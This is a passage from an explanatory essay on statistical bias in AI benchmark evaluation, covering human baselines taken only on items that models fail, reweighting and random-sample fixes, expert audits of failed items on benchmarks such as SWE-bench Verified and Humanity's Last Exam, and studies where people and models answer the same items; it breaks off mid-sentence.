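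The evaluator can't tell from the hard subset which of these cases applies. Every item in it has *S* = 1, so *S* doesn't vary and the evaluator can't calculate its covariance with anything. In all three benchmarks in the table, people would score 50% on the same 150 hard items, so the human data would be identical.

| Accuracy on the other 850 items | Accuracy on the full benchmark | Error from using 50% |
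|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 38 points too low |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 30% | 33% | 17 points too high |

### Reweighting the hard items

Survey statisticians often work with samples in which some units had a better chance of selection than others. They correct for this with *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If a benchmark has *N* items and *π* is the probability of selecting a given item, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of *H* is

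(1 / *N*) × the sum of *h* / *π* over the selected items.

For example, an item with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times whenever it appears in the sample. On average, it therefore contributes people's accuracy on that item, as it would if they answered every item.

The method works only if every item has a chance of selection. Kim and Wang define a probability sample as one in which every element has a "known and nonzero probability of being selected". If an evaluator selects every item that models fail and no others, the failed items have a selection probability of 1 and the passed items have a probability of 0, so no weight can make up for the missing items. In the example, the formula would give 150 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 7.5%. This is the bottom of the range for *H*, because the formula in effect counts every missing item as one that people got wrong.

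*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) addresses the same problem in a different setting, where analysts use records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. If the old policy never took a certain action in some kind of case, there are no results to reweight for that action in those cases. One option is to substitute the lowest and then the highest possible outcome for the missing results, which gives a range like the one above.

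Chance in the models' answers makes it possible to partly work around this problem. In the earlier example of regression toward the mean, about 40 of the 800 easier items entered the hard subset by chance. Each easier item had a 5% chance of selection, so each of the 40 would count 20 times, and together they would represent all 800.

In practice, this weighting is unreliable. The evaluator has to know each item's pass rate, which takes many runs, and small errors in that rate can change the weight a lot. An item with an estimated pass rate of 95% counts 20 times, but if the true rate is 98%, it should count 50 times. Items that the model always passes still have no chance of selection, and strong models may always pass most of the benchmark.

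Evaluators could weight the hard items so that their mix of topics matches the full benchmark's. In the hard set of *DEONTICBENCH*, for example, each airline task would count about 4 times and each housing-law task about 68 times. But this assumes that, within each topic, people find the selected tasks as hard as the others. Kim and Wang's weighting methods rely on a similar assumption, that selection doesn't depend on the outcome once the known characteristics are taken into account. This assumption is probably false for a hard subset, because the evaluator chose the housing tasks that models failed, and people may find those tasks unusually hard too.

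### Adding a random sample of the other items

The simplest solution is to test people on some of the items that the rule left out. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 150 hard items and adds 150 drawn at random from the other 850. If people score 90% on the random items, then

*H* = (0.15 × 50%) + (0.85 × 90%) = 84%.

The evaluator must weight the two groups because each hard item represents only itself, while each random item represents 850 / 150, or about 5.7, items. A simple average over all 300 items would give 70%, which is 14 points too low.

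The estimate has some error because a different random draw would have produced different items. With 150 items and a score of 90%, the standard error of *H_rest* is at most about 2.2 points, after correcting for the share of the 850 items sampled. The 850 items make up 85% of the benchmark, so the standard error of *H* is about 1.9 points. The hard items add no item-sampling error because people answered all of them. A 95% interval for *H* would run from about 80% to 88%, compared with a possible range of 7.5% to 92.5% without the random items. Differences between participants would add to the error.

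Even a small random sample helps a lot. With 30 random items and the same 90% score, the standard error of *H* would be about 4.6 points, which gives a margin of roughly 9 points either way.

The evaluator could instead draw all 300 items at random from the full benchmark. The standard error would be about 1.8 points, almost the same as in the mixed design, but only about 45 of the items would be hard. The mixed design includes all 150 hard items, so it provides far more material for studying why models fail.

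Evaluators can therefore oversample hard items, provided that every other item also has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight the results to account for those chances. Taking only hard items does not meet this condition, because most of the benchmark has no chance of being selected.

Control items don't automatically solve the problem. Ye and colleagues took theirs only from the questions that every model had answered correctly. The questions between those and the 20 hardest could not be selected, so even if people scored perfectly on both groups, we would not know how they would do on the questions in between. An estimate for the full benchmark needs controls drawn from all the items outside the subset.

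### Assuming a score for the untested items

Some evaluators would rather assume a value for *H_rest* than collect more data. A common intuition is that people would get nearly everything else right, since even the models can do it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the example, and supposing that the items have four options each, this gives:

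| Assumption about the other 850 items | Range for *H* |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| People do at least as well as guessing (25%) | 28.8% to 92.5% |
| People do at least as well as on the hard items (50%) | 50% to 92.5% |
| People get at least 80% right | 75.5% to 92.5% |
| People get everything right | 92.5% |

It is quite safe to assume that people do at least as well as guessing. Assuming that they do at least as well as on the hard items is plausible for many benchmarks, but it already rules out the possibility that the subset score overstates human performance on the full benchmark. The last assumption gives a single figure, which is the highest value that the data allow. Manski calls extrapolating from untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". Whether the label fits here depends on the benchmark. Near-perfect human scores may be realistic on a test of everyday perception,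 but they are not on graduate-level science questions.

*AwarenessBench* assumes some of its human scores, which can affect its comparison of people with models. It has 14,381 items, far too many for a person to answer, so the researchers prepared a smaller set for the human study. In a pilot, all three participants got every item right on two tasks: recognising their own writing and recognising requests for harmful help. The researchers then dropped these tasks from the human study and assigned people 100% on both, but still tested the models on them in full.

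The pilot is some evidence that people find these tasks easy, but three participants are too few to establish that human accuracy is exactly 100%. If each had answered ten items on a task, the minimum the researchers set for sampling, participants with a true accuracy of 90% would answer all 30 correctly about 4% of the time.

The assigned scores also have a large effect on the human result. *AwarenessBench* averages the tasks within each of its four kinds of awareness, then averages the four results. The human comparison includes two self-awareness tasks and four situational-awareness tasks, with one assigned score in each group. The two assigned scores therefore account for half of people's self-awareness score and three sixteenths of their overall score. If people would have scored 95% on both tasks, their overall score would be 0.9 points lower. This change in an assumption about untested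 items would be larger than the measured 0.1-point gap between the engineers, the best human group, who scored 66.7 overall, and the best model, which scored 66.8.

The assumption also helps explain the study's largest human advantage. The weakest group of people beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness, and half of the human score in that comparison is the assigned 100%.

### Predicting the missing scores with item response theory

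*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that test designers use to compare people who have taken different questions. It could in principle predict how people would do on items they haven't seen. In its simplest form, each test taker has an ability *θ*, each item has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises as ability exceeds difficulty.

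An evaluator could apply this to a hard subset by first estimating every item's difficulty from the models' results on the full benchmark. The evaluator would then estimate people's ability on the same scale from their score on the hard subset, and use the formula to predict their accuracy on the items they haven't seen.

Suppose the models' results put the 150 hard items at a difficulty of 2 and the other 850 at −1. People get 50% of the hard items right, so their ability is 2. The formula predicts they would get 95% of the other items right, which gives a full-benchmark score of 88%.

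The prediction depends on items ranking in the same order of difficulty for people and models. If people found a quarter of the other 850 items as hard as the 150 in the subset, their accuracy on the 850 would be about 84% and their score on the full benchmark about 79%. The method would still predict 88%, because people's answers to the 150 would be the same.

There are good reasons to doubt that the items have the same order of difficulty for people and models. NIST found a weak relationship between model-based difficulty estimates and the question writers' labels. In *TASE*, the strongest models came close to human performance at counting how often a word appears, but even the best did poorly at reordering words. A single difficulty scale would rate the reordering items as much harder than the counting items, and there is little reason to expect people to find such a large difference.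 The opposite results for metacognition and social awareness in *AwarenessBench* are also hard to reconcile with one ability score per test taker.

More complex versions of the theory give each test taker several abilities, such as arithmetic and vocabulary. These versions may better describe the differences between people and models, but they require human answers to items that measure each ability. If models pass all the vocabulary items, the hard subset won't contain any, so testing people on it won't measure their vocabulary.

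The theory is more useful once people have answered a random sample of the other items. The evaluator can then check whether the models' difficulty estimates predict human accuracy on those items. If they do, combining these estimates with the human answers could give a more precise estimate of *H* than the random sample alone.

### Human baselines from random items

Several benchmarks avoid the problem by selecting the human subset at random. The UK Health Security Agency did this for PubHealthBench, a set of 8,090 multiple-choice questions about government health guidance. Experts reviewed 800 randomly chosen questions, and the researchers randomly drew 600 of these for the human test (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025, *Healthy LLMs?*). Five people, none of them trained public health specialists, answered the questions using search engines but no AI tools, and got 88% right.

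With 600 random questions, item sampling gives a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 90%. The researchers also kept the questions that the experts had judged invalid, an estimated 5.5% of the benchmark. Removing them would probably have raised the human score, but the estimate would then have covered only the valid questions, and the researchers wanted a figure comparable to the models' scores on the full benchmark.

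Across 21 models, accuracy on the full benchmark and on the reviewed questions differed by less than one percentage point on average, which supports using a random subset. However, choosing questions at random doesn't make the test takers representative. All five worked for the agency, and five people are too few to show how much the public varies. The interval estimates how those five people might have done on other questions, so it is little help in predicting how five other people would have done.

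Small random samples are unbiased but imprecise. *PRISMM-Bench* tests how well people and models spot inconsistencies in scientific papers. People got 77.5% of 40 random items right when they saw only the relevant excerpts, and item sampling alone puts an interval of about 62% to 88% around that score. They got 65.0% right when they had to work from the whole paper.

These 40 items were relatively easy for two of the models. InternVL3.5 38B, for example, scored 71.1% on the excerpts in the human study but averaged 58.6% across the researchers' simulated draws. *PRISMM-Bench* argues that a more typical draw would therefore have shown a larger human advantage. That would be true if people's accuracy stayed at 77.5%, but if the 40 items were also easier than average for people, a more typical draw would have lowered both scores, and the gap might not have grown. The simulation used only the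 models' answers, so it can't show whether the items were easier for people too.

The human subset in *AwarenessBench* has a similar limitation. The researchers grouped items by how hard the models found them, sampled from each group, and chose the subset that best preserved the pattern of the models' scores. The models' overall scores on this subset had a correlation of 0.870 with their scores on the full benchmark. A correlation this high means the models ranked in a similar order, but the subset could still be easier or harder than the full benchmark. Seventeen of the 18 models scored higher on the subset, and the average increase across all 18 was 4.8 points. It is unknown whether people also found the subset easier.

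Some tasks in the full benchmark are already hard subsets of the tests their questions came from. For all four social-awareness tasks and for causal inference, the researchers removed every question that all three screening models answered correctly. Even if people had answered all 14,381 items, their score on social awareness would not show how well they do on the original tests.

Zhao and colleagues used larger random samples for *TASE*, with 200 questions for each type of task and three native speakers for each language. They too compared results on the samples with results on the full dataset. Only models had answered the full dataset, so this comparison can't confirm that the samples were typical for people. The researchers didn't need that confirmation because they drew the questions uniformly at random.

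## What experts find when they audit failed items

In an audit, experts decide whether an item is sound by looking at the question, the answer key or grader, and often the model's answer. In recent audits of failed items, experts judged anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of them defective. Most of these audits left out the items that models passed, so they don't show how common defects are in the full benchmark. If evaluators correct scores only for defects in failed items, the corrected scores may be too high.

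### Why failed items contain more than their share of defects

If an answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer still fails the item. Defective items therefore tend to end up among the failures however good the model is, while sound items end up there only when the model makes a mistake. Let *d* be the share of a benchmark's items that are defective, and *q* the share of the sound items that the model fails. If the model fails every defective item, the defective share of its failures is

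*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) · *q*).

Suppose 5% of the items are defective.

| Sound items that the model fails | Defective share of its failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

The benchmark is the same in every row. As models improve, they fail fewer sound items, so defective items make up a larger share of the failures that remain. Experts who find defects in most of the items a strong model fails may have found them in only a few per cent of the benchmark.

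Every question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, passed such a filter. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam*, five of the best models of late 2024 attempted each submitted question, and only questions that all five failed went on to expert review. A question with a wrong answer key would nearly always pass that stage. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions as having unambiguous, easily verified solutions. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

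In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human reviewers and its own AI tools to check HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key lists oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, and that it would probably be a solid, not a gas.

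HLE's organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one expert's objection was enough. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object before a question counts as faulty.

### The 138 difficult tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from a real bug report or request in an open-source Python project. A model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check that the fix works, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by asking three software engineers to review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed free of serious problems.

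By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 "did not consistently solve". The post gives no cut-off for "consistently", so o3 may have solved some of these tasks in many of its runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

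The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82.

| Verdict | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a detail that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features that the description doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. According to the bug report, Pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. A programmer could fix this in many ways, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original fix added and the task description never mentions. If a model fixes the bug without creating a function of that name, the import fails and the model fails the task.

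The second team rechecked only the tasks that the engineers had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find flaws the engineers had missed. The count of 82 flawed tasks out of 138 is therefore fairly cautious.

The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If all 362 unaudited tasks were also flawed, the rate would be 88.8%. The true rate is probably much closer to 16.4%, because a task that o3 solves almost every time is unlikely to have tests that reject most correct fixes, though its tests could still accept wrong ones. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, so it isn't the defect rate for the whole benchmark.

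OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person, but its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. Passing a flawed task can therefore be a sign that the original fix was in a model's training data.

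### Why other estimates for the same benchmark are lower

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Including the tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved, at the same rate, raises the estimate to 10%. This method counts every task that three or more entries solved as valid, although Brand and Denain reviewed none of those.

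OpenAI's 16.4% is above the top of this range even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in defect rates. If the 40 tasks were a random sample of the unsolved ones, a 95% interval around 35% would run from about 22% to 50%, still below 59.4%. The choice of tasks doesn't explain it either, because tasks that every entry failed should contain more defects than tasks that o3 sometimes solved. Brand and Denain also say they were deliberately strict, to estimate an upper bound.

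The number of reviewers is a more likely explanation. If each engineer has a 50% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is a 98% chance that at least one of six working independently will notice it. Engineers with more time or experience may also have noticed subtler flaws.

Another check produced an even lower figure. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 31 AI-written fixes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid fix for only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). This check and OpenAI's audit measure different things, because a task can have narrow tests even when the fix under review is wrong for another reason.

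The maintainers judged fixes by whether they would accept them into their project, which requires tidy code as well as working code. They would have accepted only 68% of a sample of the original human fixes, although the projects had adopted all of them. The 31 fixes were also not a random sample, since they came from a pilot and a later spot check. Even if they had been random, one task in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

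### Hiding the failed items among easy ones

Neither OpenAI's engineers nor Brand and Denain audited tasks that models reliably solve, so it is unclear how many flaws they would have reported in those. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in their bioengineering audit by mixing 20 easy control questions with the 20 hard ones and not telling the experts which were which. At most 3 of the 21 models had answered any of the hard questions correctly. Seventeen experts cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question.

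| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 easiest | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The experts wanted to change 80% of the hard questions and 25% of the easy ones. If their verdicts were unrelated to difficulty, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 audits. Individual votes followed the same pattern, with 36% of the votes on hard questions being to keep them, compared with 78% of the votes on easy ones.

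Experts who are looking for problems will find some in almost any set of questions, and these experts wanted to change a quarter of the questions that every model got right. The fact that they wanted to change 80% of the failed questions therefore doesn't show that bad questions explain 80% of the failures. The 55-point difference between the two groups is a better measure of how concentrated the defects are in the failed questions. With only 20 questions in each group, the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 24 to 73 points.

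Experts who know that every model failed a question have a reason to be suspicious of it, and may search harder for a flaw or resolve a doubt against the question. If they know that every model passed, they may approve it with little scrutiny. Blinding experts to the models' results makes both less likely, although they could still guess that an obscure question was one of the hard ones.

The audit doesn't prove that the flaws caused the failures. A "revise" rating can mean that an item has a wrong answer key or just a clumsy phrase. In their comments, reviewers often pointed to ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", and questions with more than one defensible answer. To show that these problems misled the models, Ye and colleagues would need to rerun the models on corrected questions, which they have not done.

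### Defect rates in other subjects

The highest defect rates come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to audit questions in their own subfields. On four benchmarks, these experts audited only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

| Benchmark | Failed questions | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model wrong |
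|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in 12 of the 250 cases, or about 5%. The formula above predicts a low share like this for a model that rarely fails a sound question.

Any physicist can confirm the grading faults, so blinding would add little. On one PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls of weight *P*, the model gave the tension as *P*/(3√6). The answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

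Testing people would add more on HLE-Physics, where most of the verdicts concern the questions and answer keys. Deciding whether a problem leaves out a necessary assumption takes judgment, and the auditors could see the model's answers when they decided. They also had no HLE-Physics questions that the model had passed for comparison. Some of the 86 questions may therefore have the kinds of flaws that Ye and colleagues' experts also found in easy questions.

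Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index *alone* is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients. The answer key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

The auditor in this study was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%). It also audited 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed, and objected to 60 of those keys (13%). The difference suggests that defects are concentrated in the questions that every model misses. However, an auditor that learned from text similar to the twelve models' may make the same mistakes and reject a correct key. No clinician has checked its verdicts, so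 the 65 questions are candidates for expert review.

Some audits of difficult items have found that most were sound. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, experts re-examined 462 questions that automatic checks had flagged, partly because two leading models scored badly on them. They corrected 112 (24%) and left the other 350 unchanged.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and reviewed each question that at most one model answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see. A question that needs a missing image is defective as a test of a model, even though it was a good exam question.

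### Searching for defects beyond the failed items

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit later in 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

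Because the filter didn't depend on failures alone, it could catch tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent review did so for 4.1% (about 30). An audit of failed tasks would miss many of these tasks, because weak tests make a task easier to pass.

The best model on the benchmark passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so this model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these passes may be deserved, since a good fix can happen to satisfy an overly strict test.

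The 30% estimate may be too low, because no engineer reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Since the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, it is also unclear how often they would have called an ordinary task broken.

Researchers also look for flawed items by checking models' results for unusual patterns. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) assumed that a benchmark measures a single ability. If it does, models that get one item right should tend to do better on the others, so the correlation between any two items should not be negative. They calculated each item's average correlation with the rest and sent the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks to reviewers, most of them specialists in the subject. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the 50 items.

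This method can flag an item that most models pass, for example if weaker models get it right and stronger ones don't. But like discrimination, it can't assess items that every model fails, so it works best alongside a review of those items. It also needs many models: Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. The method may also flag sound items if the benchmark measures several abilities.

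The results of Truong and colleagues also show how much a defect rate depends on what counts as a defect. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier researchers found that 88 of 997 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults. They judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, about 28 of them because of the grader. On one question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

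### Why repairing only the failures raises scores

After an audit, evaluators often correct or delete the defective items and recalculate the scores. If they audited only failures, the new scores are biased upward.

A defective item can cause two kinds of scoring error. In an unjust failure, the model's answer is right but the grader marks it wrong. In an unjust pass, the answer is wrong but the grader accepts it, perhaps because the key contains the same mistake or the tests are too weak. Let *T* be the score that the model deserves, *a* the share of items with unjust failures, and *b* the share with unjust passes. Then

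original score = *T* − *a* + *b*, and score after repairing only the failures = *T* + *b*.

Suppose the grader accepts a model's answers to 700 of 1,000 items. Experts audit the 300 failures and find that 60 were wrongly marked, so the score rises from 70% to 76%. If 40 of the 700 passes were also wrongly marked, the correct score is 72%, and the audit has changed a score that was 2 points too low into one that is 4 points too high. Correcting only the failures makes the score less accurate whenever the number of wrongful failures is less than twice the number of wrongful passes.

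Unjust passes are probably more common on software tasks than on physics problems with exact answers, because many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have weak tests. On a physics problem, a model passes unjustly only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which should be rare unless it memorised the key.

Deleting defective items also reduces the number of items that the score is based on. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on the 202 questions in HLE-Physics, or about 95.5 correct answers. Ansari and colleagues excluded the 86 questions that they judged faulty, all of which the model had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. If it also failed them all in the scored runs, deleting them would raise its score to 95.5 / 116, or 82%, with no change to its answers or grades. Its actual score after the exclusion was 78.7%.

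Deletion alone can therefore account for the entire rise. The corrected score isn't wrong, because faulty questions should not count. But deleting any 86 questions the model had failed, faulty or not, would have raised the score just as much, so the rise is not further evidence that these questions were faulty. The auditors also didn't examine the other 104 questions, so any undeserved passes among them still count.

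One-sided repair can also favour the model whose failures determined which items to audit, because other models will have passed some of the items it failed. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol was last of three models before the audit and first after it. On UGPhysics it moved from second to first, and on the other two benchmarks in the table its lead grew. On CMT-Benchmark, where the experts audited all 50 questions, its lead over Claude Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2. The bias would produce this pattern, but changes in grading also affected some of these scores. On a sixth benchmark, CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from 3.7 to 9.3 points even though the experts had not chosen questions by its failures.

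Scores can rise substantially even when the audit is not limited to questions that models failed. On CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired 29 questions and excluded one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions in HLE, including those that models passed. It accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The average score of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points. Wrong answer keys and unclear questions evidently lower scores, but a rise after a full audit is much stronger evidence of this than a rise after an audit of failures alone.

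Including some easy items in an audit reduces the bias but may not remove it. Ye and colleagues withheld the 16 hard and 5 easy questions that their experts wanted to change. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 90% of the remaining 359 correctly. If it had failed all 16 hard questions and passed all 5 easy ones, its score on the original 380 would have been 86.3%. The experts reviewed all 20 of the hardest questions but only 20 of the far larger number that models usually pass, so they were much less likely to find undeserved passes.

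Evaluators can correct for this by checking a random sample of the passes. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose experts check 100 of the 700 passes and find 6 unjust ones. Evaluators would then estimate that about 42 of the 700 are unjust, which lowers the repaired score from 76% to about 72%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. As with control items for a human score, the sample has to come from all the passes, not just the items that every model passes.

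Repairs can also introduce new faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions. No expert confirmed those counts. Reviewers should still recheck rewritten items, preferably without knowing which ones have changed. If a repair changes the wording, both models and people need to answer the item again, because their earlier answers were to a different question.

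## Studies in which people and models answer the same items

Experts can judge whether an item is sound, but their judgment doesn't show how many people would get it right. Measuring that requires people and models to answer the same items, including some that the models pass. Several recent studies have done this, so their results show how people would have scored on only the items that models failed.

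### Stories that are hard for people and models

Abduction is reasoning to the best explanation from incomplete evidence. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested it with 120 people, eight models and 160 two-choice items. Each item gives the start and end of a very short story, then asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end people have to make something look like part of the act. The correct answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other option is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone.

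Each participant answered 40 items, so about 30 people answered each one. Their accuracy depended heavily on how the models had done.

| Items | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 160 | 78.8% |
| At least 75% of models were right | 84.6% |
| At least 75% of models were wrong | 48.7% |

If Arthur had tested people only on the items in the last row, they would have scored 30 points lower than they did on all 160. Guessing would give 50%, so an evaluator who saw only those items might have concluded that people can't do the task at all.

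An average near 50% could come from guessing, but it could also come from a mix of items that nearly everyone got right and items that nearly everyone got wrong. Some of the items that nearly everyone got wrong may have wrong answer keys. Writers made the dataset's wrong options by changing an explanation slightly so that it no longer fitted the story, but a changed explanation might still seem reasonable.

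Arthur's timing data suggest that wrong answer keys are not the whole cause. People took longer on items for which the models generated more reasoning text, even after Arthur controlled for item length. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 across the models, and it didn't change significantly when Arthur counted only items that both people and the model answered correctly. A wrong key can't explain why correct answers were slow, although ambiguous wording could.

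The 160 items had also passed an adversarial filter. Arthur drew them from a test set whose creators had used BERT, an early language model, to select the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart. People therefore scored 78.8% on filtered items, and they might do better on an unfiltered set of the same kind of story. Filtering can also leave items whose labels people dispute, as Phang and colleagues found with a different filter.

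### Puzzles and quiz questions

In other studies, people and models differ more in which items are hard for them. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) uses spatial puzzles drawn by a program that also produces the answer keys, so a wrong key is unlikely. In some puzzles, the solver sees an unfolded cube and must say which face will end up opposite a highlighted one. In others, the solver counts the blocks in a partly hidden tower or the connected regions in a grid.

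Thirty adults attempted 60 of the 900 puzzles and averaged 80.8% on cubes, 68.8% on towers and 64.3% on grids. The models were tested on all 300 puzzles of each kind. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3% on cubes, 33.3% on towers and 28.3% on grids, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower on all three.

Lin also compared people and models on each of the 60 shared puzzles. A puzzle counted as easy for people if at least 80% of them solved it, and as hard if fewer than 70% did. The other 19 fell in between.

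| Puzzles | Both models wrong | One model right | Both models right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people (19) | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Hard for people (22) | 16 | 4 | 2 |

The five easy puzzles that both models missed are good candidates for model-specific failures. But both models missed 73% of the puzzles that people found hard and only 26% of those that people found easy, so people and models also struggle with many of the same puzzles in *StateSight*. Some of this overlap comes from the mix of puzzles, because towers and grids were harder than cubes for both people and models. Lin's counts combine the three kinds, so they don't show whether people and models struggle with the same towers or the same grids.

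Lin ran both models with reasoning turned off and ran GPT-5.5 with low image detail. Some of the five failures might therefore disappear under other settings.

In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) identified a feature of quiz questions that affects models but hardly affects people. They collected 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app, where players can answer before the question ends. Players averaged 41.6%. GPT-4o, now an old model, got 95.0% right when it saw the whole question.

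GPT-4o missed 3.4% of the questions whose answer has its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% of those whose answer has no Wikipedia entry. Players scored 41.9% and 40.5% on the same two groups. Questions without an entry make up 11% of the full set and about 28% of GPT-4o's failures, but this change in the mix would lower the players' score on a hard subset by only about 0.3 points.

Models also did relatively badly on questions with numerical answers, such as how many US states have a coastline. Sarashina2, a model trained mainly on Japanese text, scored 83.7% on these and 91.8% overall, while players scored 39.7% and 41.6%.

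Players' and models' error rates were positively correlated overall, so other sources of difficulty must affect both. However, in half of the settings that Sugiura and colleagues tested, the models' error rate was highest on questions that only 20% to 40% of players had missed. One question that players found fairly easy asks for a portable camping light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek word for "torch". Two thirds of players answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

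### Equal scores with different failures

Two test takers with the same score on a full benchmark can have very different scores on a hard subset. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares how well people and models answer questions from a collection of 800 PDF documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82.2% on 500 questions using the same search tool, but they disagreed on 107 of those questions. People failed 86 in total.

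| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini right** | 360 | 53 |
| **Gemini wrong** | 54 | 33 |

These counts give scores slightly above 82.2%, probably because the published scores include a correction for mistakes by the automatic grader.

Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance. People and Gemini were both right or both wrong on 393 of the 500 questions, or 78.6%. That sounds like a lot, but two test takers with these scores would agree on about 71.4% even if their failures were unrelated, because both are usually right. Kappa is therefore

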